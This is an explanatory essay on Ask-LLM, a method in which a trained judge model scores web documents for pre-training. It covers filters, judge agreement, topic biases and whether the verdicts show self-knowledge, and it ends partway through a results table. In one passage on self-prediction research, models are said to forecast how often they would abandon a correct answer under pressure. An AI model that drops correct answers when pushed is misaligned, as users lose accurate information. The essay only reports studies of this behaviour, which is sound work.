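# Ask-LLM data selection and what a model's verdict on training data shows about its self-knowledge

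## How training text is chosen, and three things a model's verdict could show

Ask-LLM selects training text for a language model (the learner) by asking another, already trained model (the judge) whether each candidate document would be informative for training. The probability the judge assigns to "yes" is the document's score, and high-scoring documents go into the training set. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and found that models trained on the selected tenth of a web corpus outperformed models trained on all of it.

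Such a result might suggest that the judge knows what good training data is, and perhaps even what data would be good for itself. Whether the result shows this depends on what "good" means, and working that out requires knowing how developers choose training text.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and filters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It acquires most of its ability in pre-training, when an optimisation procedure uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, specially prepared set. In supervised fine-tuning, the set consists of curated pairs of instruction and response (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection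 for Reasoning*). According to figures collected in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of the open Olmo 3 models used 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training and 45 billion for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures were 8 trillion and 37.5 billion.

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers have to automate the choice of pre-training text. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is poor. *DataComp-LM* (2024) lists leftover page code, error messages and stock tickers among what developers remove. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, adds factual errors, bad grammar, duplication, and a shortage of technical writing and less common languages. Between 3 and 14 per cent of the tokens in such corpora recur in near-identical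 form elsewhere. A quality filter is any procedure that scores documents and keeps the high-scoring ones, and it can remove most of the text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran standard filters over a random sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English left 28.2 per cent of the tokens, the recipe behind the RefinedWeb dataset left 13 per cent, and the recipe behind DCLM-Baseline left 2.1 per cent.

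Hand-written rules do the coarse filtering. One rule that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", which leaves about half the tokens. Another discards pages in which too many lines, paragraphs or short phrases repeat.

Perplexity filters use a language model as the measuring instrument. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

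$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the researchers scored documents with a very simple model trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles, then kept those within a chosen band of scores, such as the middle half. This approach can fail because predictable text is not always useful. Sachdeva and colleagues found that perplexity filters kept questions without answers and pages of repeated stock phrases, but removed an informative article about an art installation in Manchester, probably because its word combinations were unusual.

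Classifiers trained on reference text are the most common quality filters, and the developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the procedure. A developer takes a small trusted collection and an equal number of crawled documents, converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content (an embedding), and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives every crawled document a probability of belonging to the trusted collection, and the developer keeps the top fraction. If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score of a document x is

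$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

So a document can score highly because it is rare on the web, as well as because it resembles the trusted text. Nait Saada and colleagues trained learners of 350 million parameters on stricter and stricter selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but for most of the trusted collections they tried, the learner eventually became worse at predicting the trusted collection itself. The filter improved accuracy, but not by finding text similar to the trusted collections.

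Coverage sampling aims for breadth and ignores the merit of individual documents. The sampler embeds all the documents, estimates how many others lie close to each one, and draws fewer from the crowded regions, so that a topic with a million near-copies does not crowd out a rare one.

Developers usually chain several filters together. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model pre-trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a pipeline that starts with text extraction and rules, then uses fine-tuned language models to rate each document on factual accuracy, coherence, density of information and several other qualities. Ask-LLM is also a model-based rater. Rank correlation, which measures how closely two filters agree on the order of the same documents, can help show whether Ask-LLM merely reproduces a filter that needs less compute. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of document pairs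 that both filters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four documents make six pairs; if two filters agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Another version, Spearman's rho, correlates the documents' positions in the two rankings and comes to 0.8 in the same case. Both run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. On 500,000 documents, Sachdeva and colleagues found a tau close to zero between Ask-LLM scores and perplexity, so the scores do not simply measure how predictable a text is.

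### Training value

The purpose of all these filters is a better learner. The training value of a document, or of a set of documents, is how much training on it improves a given learner on a given set of tests. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write a closely related quantity as

$$\Delta_f(a\mid\theta_t,w,B_t),$$

the change in a test metric f that follows from a change a to the data, for a learner with parameters θ at time t, with w as the mixture of its other training data and B as the training budget still left. Everything to the right of the bar is a fact about the situation. None of it is in the document.

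Suppose a developer is considering whether to add a collection of worked algebra problems to the training set, and measures the change in test scores, in percentage points, under three conditions.

| Learner and its other training text | Algebra test | Story-completion test |
|---|---|---|
| Small learner, general web text | +1 | −2 |
| Large learner, general web text | +6 | 0 |
| Large learner, web text that already includes similar algebra problems | +1 | 0 |

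The training value of one unchanged collection runs from −2 to +6. Published experiments show each of these shifts in real models.

Which training text works best can depend on the learner and on the stage of training. Dang and colleagues collected answers to mathematics problems from two strong models and fine-tuned smaller models on them. For each problem, they kept either the answer to which the learner assigned the highest probability before fine-tuning or the one to which it assigned the lowest. After five passes over the data, a learner with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the probable answers on nine of ten tests and tied on the other. A learner with 8 billion parameters did better with the improbable answers on nine of ten, though some margins were tiny. After only one pass, the larger learner had also done better with the probable answers on nine of the ten tests. The stage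 of training matters in pre-training too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers 18 variants of the open Pythia models, each at 154 saved points in training, and reports that the kinds of text that most moved the models toward their final state changed during training.

The choice of tests can reverse a verdict on training data. *Organize the Web* (2025) tuned one mix of topics for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and another for HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of everyday scenes. The MMLU mix raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 32.3 but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 52.7. The HellaSwag mix raised the HellaSwag score to 60.1 and left the MMLU score about the same, at 30.1.

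For the rest of the training set, the clearest effect comes from repetition. A strict filter leaves little text, so a long training run passes over the same documents many times and gains less from each pass. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) demonstrates this for models that learn from images with captions. A filter that kept about a tenth of the data gave better results at small computing budgets, but the unfiltered data overtook it once training had gone over each filtered example around 32 times. Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal for language models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training. For most of the filters, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever catching up when trained on unfiltered data. They estimate that training on the full Common Crawl would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations before using no filter became the best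 choice. That is some two thousand times the largest training runs they cite, so filtering is still useful at present. Matlin and colleagues point out a further problem for methods that score documents one by one, which is that the effect of a group of documents is not the sum of the effects of its members. For example, ten copies of a good explanation may be nearly worthless together even if each would be valuable alone.

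Ask-LLM gives each document a single score, which doesn't change with the model being trained, the tests used to evaluate that model, or the other documents in the training set. At best, then, the scores can rank documents by something like their average training value across the situations in which developers use the scores.

### Three claims and the test for each

Suppose that a learner does improve on the documents to which a judge answered "yes". Three different claims about the judge could follow.

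The weakest of the three is that the judge can tell good text from bad as a person would. To test this, researchers ask several people to rate the same documents and compute the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings. They then compare that correlation with how well the people agree with one another. This test doesn't require training a learner. Deciding what to ask the raters is awkward because "high-quality" has no clear definition for pre-training text, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Wu finds that most studies use "data quality" to mean correctness or cleanness, while some include diversity, which a single document can't have.

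Human approval is also an uncertain guide to training value. Mohri and colleagues took extra web documents, shuffled the words in each, and added the resulting gibberish, which any human rater would have rejected, to an ordinary training set. It harmed a model with 15 million parameters. But a model with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, predicted normal text better with the shuffled documents than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, which had eight times as much gibberish as ordinary text. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

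A stronger claim is that the judge can predict which text improves a model. Testing it requires scoring the candidates first, training on each separately, and checking whether the scores predict the results. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for fine-tuning. In each of six subject areas, the study fine-tuned the same base models on each of 8 to 14 candidate datasets and correlated the datasets' scores with the measured performance. It used the Pearson correlation, which takes account of the distances between scores as well as their order. Many existing measures of quality and diversity failed, predicting well in one area and in the wrong direction in another. The small number of datasets limits the test, because with eight of them a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

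Most studies of filters, including the one that introduced Ask-LLM, instead report that training on the top-scoring fraction beat training on everything or on a random sample. Liang and colleagues object that this doesn't show how reliable the scores are as predictors. They are right, because a filter that only discarded the worst pages could win such a comparison even if it ranked the remaining pages arbitrarily. It is more informative to train separate learners on low-, middle- and high-scoring text. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) did this in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* for four simple measures of fine-tuning examples, using 48 training runs and roughly equal numbers of tokens in each group.

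Their results also show how a score can succeed for the wrong reason. One measure was the similarity in meaning between an instruction and its response. On one dataset, the examples with high similarity gave the best learner, but on another, the middle group did. Necula and colleagues traced the difference to the length of the response relative to the prompt. Examples with relatively long responses were concentrated in the high-similarity group of the first dataset and in the middle group of the second. When they removed those examples from the second dataset, the middle group lost its advantage. A judge's "yes" could depend on some equally simple feature, so a convincing test must compare it with measures that take little compute.

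The strongest claim is that the judge has self-knowledge, meaning that it can predict better than another model which text would improve the judge. Testing this requires the judge and the learner to be the same model, and a second model for comparison. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, worked out the necessary controls for a different kind of self-prediction, in which models forecast how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They showed a model the exact test questions and asked how it would behave, then asked the same about capable AI agents in general. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour. The model's self-predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.24, compared with 0.28 for its predictions about AI agents in general and 0.35 for the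 other models' answers. Without these controls, the 0.24 correlation might have been mistaken for slight self-knowledge.

Applying the design to training data requires at least two models, A and B, each of which scores the same documents as training material for A and for B. Suppose A's scores correlate with measured training value at 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, while B's scores show the opposite pattern. Each model then judges training value for itself better than the other model does, which would be evidence of self-knowledge. If A's scores instead reach 0.5 for both learners and B's reach 0.3 for both, A is just the better judge of training text. A and B also have to be as similar as possible. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Song and colleagues that models generally predict the outputs of similar models better, and that a model's success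 with itself is only the extreme case.

There must also be something peculiar to the learner to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that other models do not have in common with it as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where r is the correlation between the model's measured behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Applied to training value, with r at 0.90 and c at 0.95, the formula gives about 0.10. Nine tenths of what could be predicted about that learner would be equally true of the others, and self-knowledge could help only with the remainder.

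The Ask-LLM experiments do not test the self-knowledge claim. Sachdeva and colleagues used instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models and Gemma-7B as judges, and trained new T5 models with 60 million and 800 million parameters as learners. Some judges came from the same family as the learners, but the question in the prompt was about training a large language model in general, and the judges had already been trained when they scored text for the untrained learners. Matlin and colleagues observe that text that helped to form an ability may add little once a model has it. "Yes" could therefore be the right answer for a document that would help the new learner but not the judge.

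A separate difficulty is that the prompt includes a rubric, written by people, under which an informative document is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful content. If the selected text trains better models, much of the improvement may come from this rubric. The judge may contribute only the ability to recognise formatting and facts, which falls under the weakest of the claims. One could measure the judge's share by asking the same question without the criteria and repeating the training runs. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous comparison of prompts.

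## How Ask-LLM scores a document, and how far its judges agree

Sachdeva and colleagues first posted Ask-LLM in February 2024. Their judges were five sizes of Flan-T5 (Small, Base, Large, XL and XXL), a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. The 2026 version adds Gemma-7B, a judge from another model family, and keeps the same prompt.

### From document to score

The prompt begins with the document, set off by rows of hash signs. A question follows about whether the text contains "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". The rubric comes next and has three criteria: good formatting, "usable knowledge of the world" and no harmful content. The prompt ends with two options, yes and no.

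The judge doesn't need to write out an answer. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary V, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The Ask-LLM score is the probability of "yes":

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_{v\in V}e^{z_v}}.$$

The score distinguishes a document at 0.55 from one at 0.98, whereas a judge answering in words would give "yes" for both. The score relies on the first token representing the judge's answer, which it doesn't always do. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of whether language models can judge the ordinary meaning of words, uses the same kind of score. Its manual check of full answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model found some that did not match the first token's probability. Such a mismatch is probably less likely with Flan-T5, whose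 fine-tuning data includes many questions with listed options.

For each document, the algorithm builds the prompt, runs the judge once and stores the score. It then returns the k documents with the highest scores. Sachdeva and colleagues ran it on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl with 364 million documents and 184 billion tokens, and chose k to keep 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.

Scoring a document takes one forward pass of the judge, which computes output probabilities from the input text. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and it usually goes over the data more than once. Scoring can still take a lot of compute if the judge is larger than the learner. By the accelerator times that Sachdeva and colleagues report, scoring C4 with Flan-T5-XL took about two fifths as much time as one training run of their 800-million-parameter learner,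 and scoring it with Flan-T5-XXL took twice as much as the training run. A developer needs to score the data only once, since later training runs can reuse the scores.

Here is an example with invented documents, two invented judges and invented probabilities.

| Document | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of how canal locks work | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lentil soup recipe with quantities | 0.81 | 0.93 |
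| Shop page for garden hoses | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Report on a village clock museum | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Forum questions with no replies | 0.07 | 0.64 |

With k = 2, judge 1 selects the canal locks and the soup, and judge 2 selects the clock museum and the canal locks. Judge 2 gives every document a higher probability than judge 1 does, but this doesn't affect the selection, which depends only on how each judge ranks the documents.

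It would have an effect under a fixed cut-off. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) describes using Ask-LLM with Mistral 7B Instruct as the judge, a slightly reworded prompt, and cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.97 instead of a chosen k. On the invented documents, a cut-off of 0.6 keeps three under judge 1 and all five under judge 2, including the unanswered questions. A cut-off of 0.97 keeps none under judge 1.

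Google used a third variant to train its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which trained on 14 trillion tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions a "quality reweighing step" inspired by Ask-LLM, which makes low-quality text rarer in the training data without a hard cutoff. In their published replies to the ICLR reviewers, Sachdeva and colleagues add that the prompt was also different, with several criteria and broad discretion for the judge over what "high quality" means. They could not disclose more, so Gemma 3 is evidence that the idea is practical at scale, but it is little evidence about the original Ask-LLM prompt.

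### The contrast with perplexity

One reviewer asked for a theoretical reason why Ask-LLM should capture quality better than perplexity does. Sachdeva and colleagues answered with two probabilities. A perplexity filter estimates

$$\Pr[x\mid D],$$

the probability of the document x according to a model trained on the data D. Ask-LLM estimates

$$\Pr[\text{yes}\mid x,R,D],$$

where R is the rubric and D is the data that trained the judge.

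Under the first expression, the model predicts the document itself, so every unusual name or word combination lowers the score, however informative the text is. Under the second, the model is given the document and predicts only the answer to a question, so unusual wording does not in itself lower the score.

D appears in both expressions, though. The judge's understanding of "informative" or "usable knowledge" comes from its own training. Sachdeva and colleagues claim only that the rubric makes the scores depend less on D, which is reasonable. The learner appears in neither expression, so the second probability can reflect at most a general idea of what helps language models learn.

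The paper illustrates the contrast with sample documents and gives the percentile each judge and perplexity model assigned them. A percentile of 97 means that the document ranked above 97 per cent of the dataset. Six of the documents are worth comparing.

| Text | Ask-LLM percentile (Small, Base, Large, XL, XXL) | Range across five perplexity models |
|---|---|---|
| A few unanswered questions to an absent lover | 2, 1, 4, 2, 5 | 87–97 |
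| Error log of a game server, with near-identical lines | all below 0.1 | 13–59 |
| Article on five giant lamps in Manchester | 8, 30, 57, 78, 97 | 16–51 |
| Note on a networking device for the Amiga computer | 1, 25, 53, 89, 98 | 1–3 |
| Miscellaneous classified advertisements | 91, 76, 59, 18, 3 | 14–18 |
| One journal reference, repeated in several citation styles | 87, 89, 95, 99, 99.9 | 97–99 |

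The unanswered questions show the advantage of Ask-LLM most clearly. Their words are common and easy to predict, so all the perplexity models rank the text highly, but every judge ranks it near the bottom.

The case about repetition is weaker, since only the smallest perplexity model ranked the error log in the upper half. The two largest ranked it in the bottom fifth, where most filters would discard it.

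Among the texts on niche topics, the Manchester article ranks low or in the middle under perplexity and very high with the largest judge, but the smallest judge ranks it lower than any of the perplexity models do. The Amiga note shows the same climb, from the 1st percentile to the 98th, and the classified advertisements fall just as steeply. Recognising an obscure but informative text seems to require a judge able to make sense of it, so asking a question is evidently not enough on its own.

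The journal reference's high scores are hard to reconcile with the rubric. The paper lists it among the high-quality samples, and all five judges placed it in the top 13 per cent. Yet it contains only one article's authors, title and publication details, repeated several times. A person looking for "usable knowledge of the world" would find very little. Perhaps the judges responded to its good formatting or its scholarly look.

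Sachdeva and colleagues picked these texts because the judges agreed on them, or because the scores rose or fell steadily with the size of the judge. The texts show what kinds of verdict occur, but not how often each one occurs.

### Why a probability, and how much the wording matters

A judge could also give each document a mark, say from 1 to 10. Sachdeva and colleagues tried this and found the marks poorly calibrated and noisy for borderline documents. The distribution of marks was also degenerate, which made sampling difficult. If a third of the corpus gets an 8, for example, there is no principled way to choose the best tenth. Likert scales, which give each step a verbal label, worked only with highly detailed criteria for particular cases. The paper gives no figures for these findings, which Sachdeva and colleagues described as qualitative in their replies to reviewers.

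As a possible explanation, they cite *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which models assessed their own answers. PaLM-2 Large wrote four answers to each of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the answers. Their main measure is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Scoring by the likelihood of the whole answer reached 39.8 per cent, or 50.1 per cent after a correction for length. Scoring by the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct reached 73.8 per cent.

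This supports asking a question rather than using perplexity, which is closely related to length-corrected likelihood. It doesn't support using probabilities rather than marks, because Ren and colleagues did not compare the two. With GPT-3, scoring by the probability of "yes" reached only 48.5 per cent, which was better than likelihood but no better than guessing.

The wording of the prompt is a bigger gap. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how rating scales affect language models' scores, cites several earlier findings that model outputs shift with a prompt's formatting, ordering and instructions. An ICLR reviewer asked how Ask-LLM's results would change without the criterion about usable knowledge, or with only the one about harmful content. Answering from judgement, Sachdeva and colleagues expected that without the knowledge criterion, more neatly formatted but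 meaningless text would pass, such as tables of numbers and filler text, though perhaps not enough to harm the learner. With only the harm criterion, they expected Ask-LLM to act as a safety filter. They had tuned the prompt little, partly because changes made no large difference during development. That may well be true, but they give no figures for it.

They suggest a check that takes little compute: score the same documents with two prompts or two judges and compute the rank correlation. They write in the paper that a correlation above 0.8 is enough to expect learners that perform similarly, though the figure in the replies is about 0.9. A lower correlation is inconclusive, since different selections can still produce equally good learners. They published this comparison for judges but not for prompts, and no two judges had a correlation close to 0.8.

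### How far the judges agree

Sachdeva and colleagues scored 500,000 documents with all six judges and computed Kendall's tau for each pair.

| | Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.19 | | | | |
| Flan-T5-Large | −0.03 | 0.09 | | | |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.01 | | |
| Flan-T5-XXL | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.42 | |
| Gemma-7B | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

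If there are no ties, the share of document pairs that two judges put in the same order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The highest correlation, 0.42 between Flan-T5-XL and XXL, therefore means that they ordered 71 per cent of pairs the same way, where two random orderings would be expected to agree on 50 per cent. The two invented judges agree about as often, since they disagree on three pairs out of ten, all involving the clock museum, which gives a tau of 0.4. Flan-T5-Large and XL, with a correlation of 0.01, agreed on 50.5 per cent of pairs. Large and XXL agreed on about 44 per cent, which is less than expected by chance.

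The perplexity models came in the same five sizes as the judges, and their correlations with one another ranged from 0.63 to 0.84. Correlations between judges and perplexity models ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, but the judges varied a great deal in what they favoured instead of predictable text. Flan-T5-Small, the smallest judge, agreed best with DSIR, which involves no question. DSIR selects documents whose single words and word pairs resemble those of Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its correlation with Flan-T5-Small was 0.36, while no other judge correlated with Flan-T5-Small at more than 0.19.

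If the documents have one correct order, for instance by their average training value, then disagreement between judges limits how well both can know which text is good for training. Whenever two judges put a pair in opposite orders, one of them is wrong. Flan-T5-Large and XL disagreed on 49.5 per cent of pairs, so their error rates must add up to at least 49.5 per cent. On the most charitable reading, at least one of them gets about a quarter of all pairs wrong. If the two make their errors independently, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the correct order. The correlation between them is 0.01, so at least one judge must correlate with the correct order at 0.1 or less, which is hardly better than guessing.

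The same reasoning gives a higher estimate of accuracy for Flan-T5-XL and XXL. If their errors were independent and they were equally skilled, each would correlate with the correct order at 0.65, the square root of 0.42, and would order about 82 per cent of pairs correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because the two models learned from the same data and are likely to share mistakes, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate.

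Perhaps the judges agree about the worst documents and differ only over the ordinary ones, where little is at stake. That would be enough for a useful filter. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that the classifier filters they studied work in much this way, by removing bad text and not by finding the best. Some arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that two judges place the same fraction f of documents at the bottom and order everything else at random. The pairs with one document from the bottom group and one from outside it make up a share of 2f(1 − f), and the judges order all of these alike. They agree on half of the remaining pairs, so

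$$\tau=2f(1-f).$$

For f = 0.3 this gives exactly 0.42, so two judges could reach the highest agreement in the table by agreeing only on which documents make up the worst 30% of C4. For f = 0.1 it gives 0.18. The agreement between Flan-T5-Large and Flan-T5-XL is 0.01, so they can't have picked even the same worst 10%, unless they tended to rank the remaining documents in opposite orders.

Sachdeva and colleagues report that learners trained on different judges' selections performed similarly. One reviewer inferred that the judges must filter alike, and asked where the consistency came from. Sachdeva and colleagues replied that the scores don't agree closely, and that a learner's performance is "an aggregate property of the training dataset". A corpus of 364 million documents could plausibly contain many different subsets that are about equally good to train on. But if very different rankings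 lead to similar learners, a learner's success is poor evidence that the judge can tell which of two documents has more training value.

Data selection can also help by changing the mixture of topics and formats in the training data. *Organize the Web* tests this for two classifier filters by matching the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produced, but choosing documents at random within them. This recovered 84 per cent of the average gain for one filter and 35 per cent for the other, DCLM-fasttext. Nobody seems to have run the same test on Ask-LLM. It would show how much of any gain comes from the choice of individual documents rather than from the mixture.

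The three most capable judges are a partial exception. Scores from Flan-T5-XL, Flan-T5-XXL and Gemma-7B correlated with one another at 0.39 to 0.42. Gemma-7B comes from a different family, yet it agreed with the two Flan-T5 models almost as well as they agreed with each other. Similar training data alone would not explain that. More likely, these three models followed the rubric well enough to apply a common standard, while the smaller ones didn't. That supports the weakest of the three claims about Ask-LLM, that a judge can tell good text from bad as a person would. It doesn't show whether text that meets the standard is more useful for training, and it has no bearing on self-knowledge.

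Flan-T5-Large's verdicts correlated with no other judge's at more than 0.09, even though it is bigger than Flan-T5-Base. This result remains unexplained, and it doesn't fit the simple idea that verdicts improve steadily with size.

All these judges are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones can agree much better. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports substantial agreement among four recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, that rated 500 training tasks for AI agents from 0 to 5 on five named criteria. Agreement also depends on the material being judged. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro labelled the attributes of test items. Overall, pairs of judges shared at least one label on 94 per cent of items in a dataset built to a fixed scheme, but on only 30 per cent in a dataset made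 without one. Most of the drop came from Gemini Pro, which agreed with the other two on only 13 per cent of the items made without the scheme. Rating random web pages with a one-sentence rubric is closer to labelling the dataset made without a scheme.

### Topic preferences and the self-reinforcing bubble

Another ICLR reviewer worried that Ask-LLM could create a "self-reinforcing bubble", in which the judging model's biases limit the diversity of the data. Sachdeva and colleagues replied by referring to an analysis in their appendix.

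Sachdeva and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500,000 documents into nine topics, using a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and named the topics by hand. For each judge and topic, they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the topic's average score and the average for the other documents, measured in standard deviations, where zero means no preference.

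The perplexity models' preferences were mild, between about −0.23 and 0.23, and the judges' were stronger. Four of the six judges gave lower scores to documents about technology, with values from −0.51 for Flan-T5-XL to −0.63 for Flan-T5-Base. If scores followed a bell curve, a filter that kept the top tenth of all documents would keep only 3 or 4 per cent of the technology documents at Flan-T5-XXL's value of −0.54. The real scores may not follow a bell curve, but an effect of this size can clearly change the mix of topics a model is trained on.

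The quality filters agree less about topics than Sachdeva and colleagues suggest. They write that the filters commonly favour business, politics and religion and disfavour technology, art and entertainment. In their figures, however, Flan-T5-Large favoured technology, at 0.19, and Flan-T5-Small was neutral on it. The four smaller Flan-T5 judges favoured politics and religion, but XXL and Gemma-7B were neutral. Three judges slightly favoured art and entertainment and three disfavoured them, one by only 0.01.

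This disagreement makes one uniform bubble less likely, because a developer who changed judges would get a different bias. It also complicates the paper's explanation of the biases. All the T5 models learned from the same pre-training text, and their perplexity scores showed similar topic preferences. The preferences varied far more when the models answered the Ask-LLM question, so Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the fine-tuning and the prompt, and less from familiarity with the pre-training text. That explains why Ask-LLM differs from perplexity, but not why Flan-T5-Base was at −0.63 on technology and Flan-T5-Large at 0.19, since both had the same pre-training text, fine-tuning tasks and prompt. That difference must have another cause, perhaps the models' size or chance variation in training.

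In their reply to the reviewer, Sachdeva and colleagues argue that following the instruction overrides the judge's bias toward familiar text, so Ask-LLM should narrow the data less than a perplexity filter would. The near-zero correlations with perplexity support the claim about bias, but the judges' topic preferences count against the claim about narrowing. Sachdeva and colleagues admit that different judges have strong preferences for some topics, and they recommend enforcing diversity separately, for example by choosing the best documents within each topic. This would fix the share of technology pages in advance, and the judge would compare those pages only with one another.

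When another reviewer asked about lost abilities, they cited a theorem that no filter of this kind is safe on every test, because one can always build a test from the documents the filter discarded. They saw little sign of such losses in their own results. However, they did not test their models on coding, because T5 models handle code badly, so a shortage of technology pages would have been harder to notice.

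The area chair found that the reply to the concern about a bubble offered explanations and suggestions "but without solid results". The experiments could not have shown whether a judge's bias reinforces itself, because that would require a model trained on one judge's selection to then select the training data for another model. Sachdeva and colleagues trained each learner on a single selection and never used a learner as a judge.

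## What training on Ask-LLM's selection achieved

A developer can accept disagreement among judges if the text they select trains good models. Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether it does by pre-training some new models on the selections and others on samples drawn in other ways.

### The experiment

The learners were T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, and T5-Large, with 800 million. A T5 model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In pre-training it learns to fill in missing stretches of text. For each learner, Sachdeva and colleagues compared 22 samplers at five sample sizes, from 10 to 80 per cent of C4's 184 billion tokens, for a total of 220 pre-training runs. Sixteen of the samplers are variants of two methods, ten of perplexity filtering and six of Ask-LLM, each with a different scoring model. The other six are random sampling, a classifier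 trained to recognise Wikipedia and books, DSIR, and three coverage samplers.

Every run used 524 billion training tokens regardless of sample size, so the model being trained saw the full corpus 2.8 times but a 10 per cent sample about 28 times. The repetition gives the model more opportunity to learn from a small, good sample, but a comparison with full data then mixes the benefit of better documents with the harm from repetition. A random sample of the same size is a fairer baseline for Ask-LLM's selection because it is repeated just as often.

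The evaluation covered 111 tasks, nearly all of them after fine-tuning. They included GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, which tests question answering about a given passage. For the other main tests, the researchers first fine-tuned each learner on FLANv2, a large collection of instructions. They then measured its scores on MMLU and on 23 difficult tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard, along with a reasoning average that consists mostly of school mathematics and a question-answering average. They reported the fine-tuning checkpoint that did best on these same four measures, which probably inflates all the scores a little but doesn't obviously favour one sampler.

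### Density, the alternative to asking

Density is the coverage sampler that Sachdeva and colleagues designed as Ask-LLM's opposite. For a document y in a dataset D, it measures the crowding around y as

$$s(y)=\sum_{x\in D}k_\lambda(x,y),$$

where k is large if the embeddings of x and y lie close together and λ sets how far "close" extends. The sampler then keeps each document with a probability proportional to 1/s(y). Suppose a corpus has 900 similar pages about phone cases and 100 about clock repair. If a phone-case page has nine times the density of a clock page, it has a ninth of the chance of selection, and the sample should contain about equal numbers of both.

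Computing the sum directly would require comparing every pair of the 364 million documents. The algorithm instead uses hash functions that usually put similar embeddings in the same bucket, then estimates the density from the bucket counts. Once the embeddings exist, this takes two passes over the data and 80 megabytes of memory.

Density may have done little more than random sampling. Its scores had a rank correlation of about zero with those of every other sampler, including the two other coverage methods, which also penalise crowding. It also showed no preference for any topic. Random numbers would have produced the same pattern. Sachdeva and colleagues say that a coverage method should show no topic preference, but a sampler that thins out crowded regions ought to favour rare topics at least slightly.

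### Results on a tenth of the corpus

The table gives the main results for T5-Large. Each sampler kept 10 per cent of C4.

| Training text | Effective model size | GLUE | SQuAD | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800M | 88.2 | 86.7 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 21.6 | 73.0 |
| Random | 713M | 88.4 | 85.9 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 20.6 | 71.5 |
| Density | 802M | 88.0 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 35.5 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
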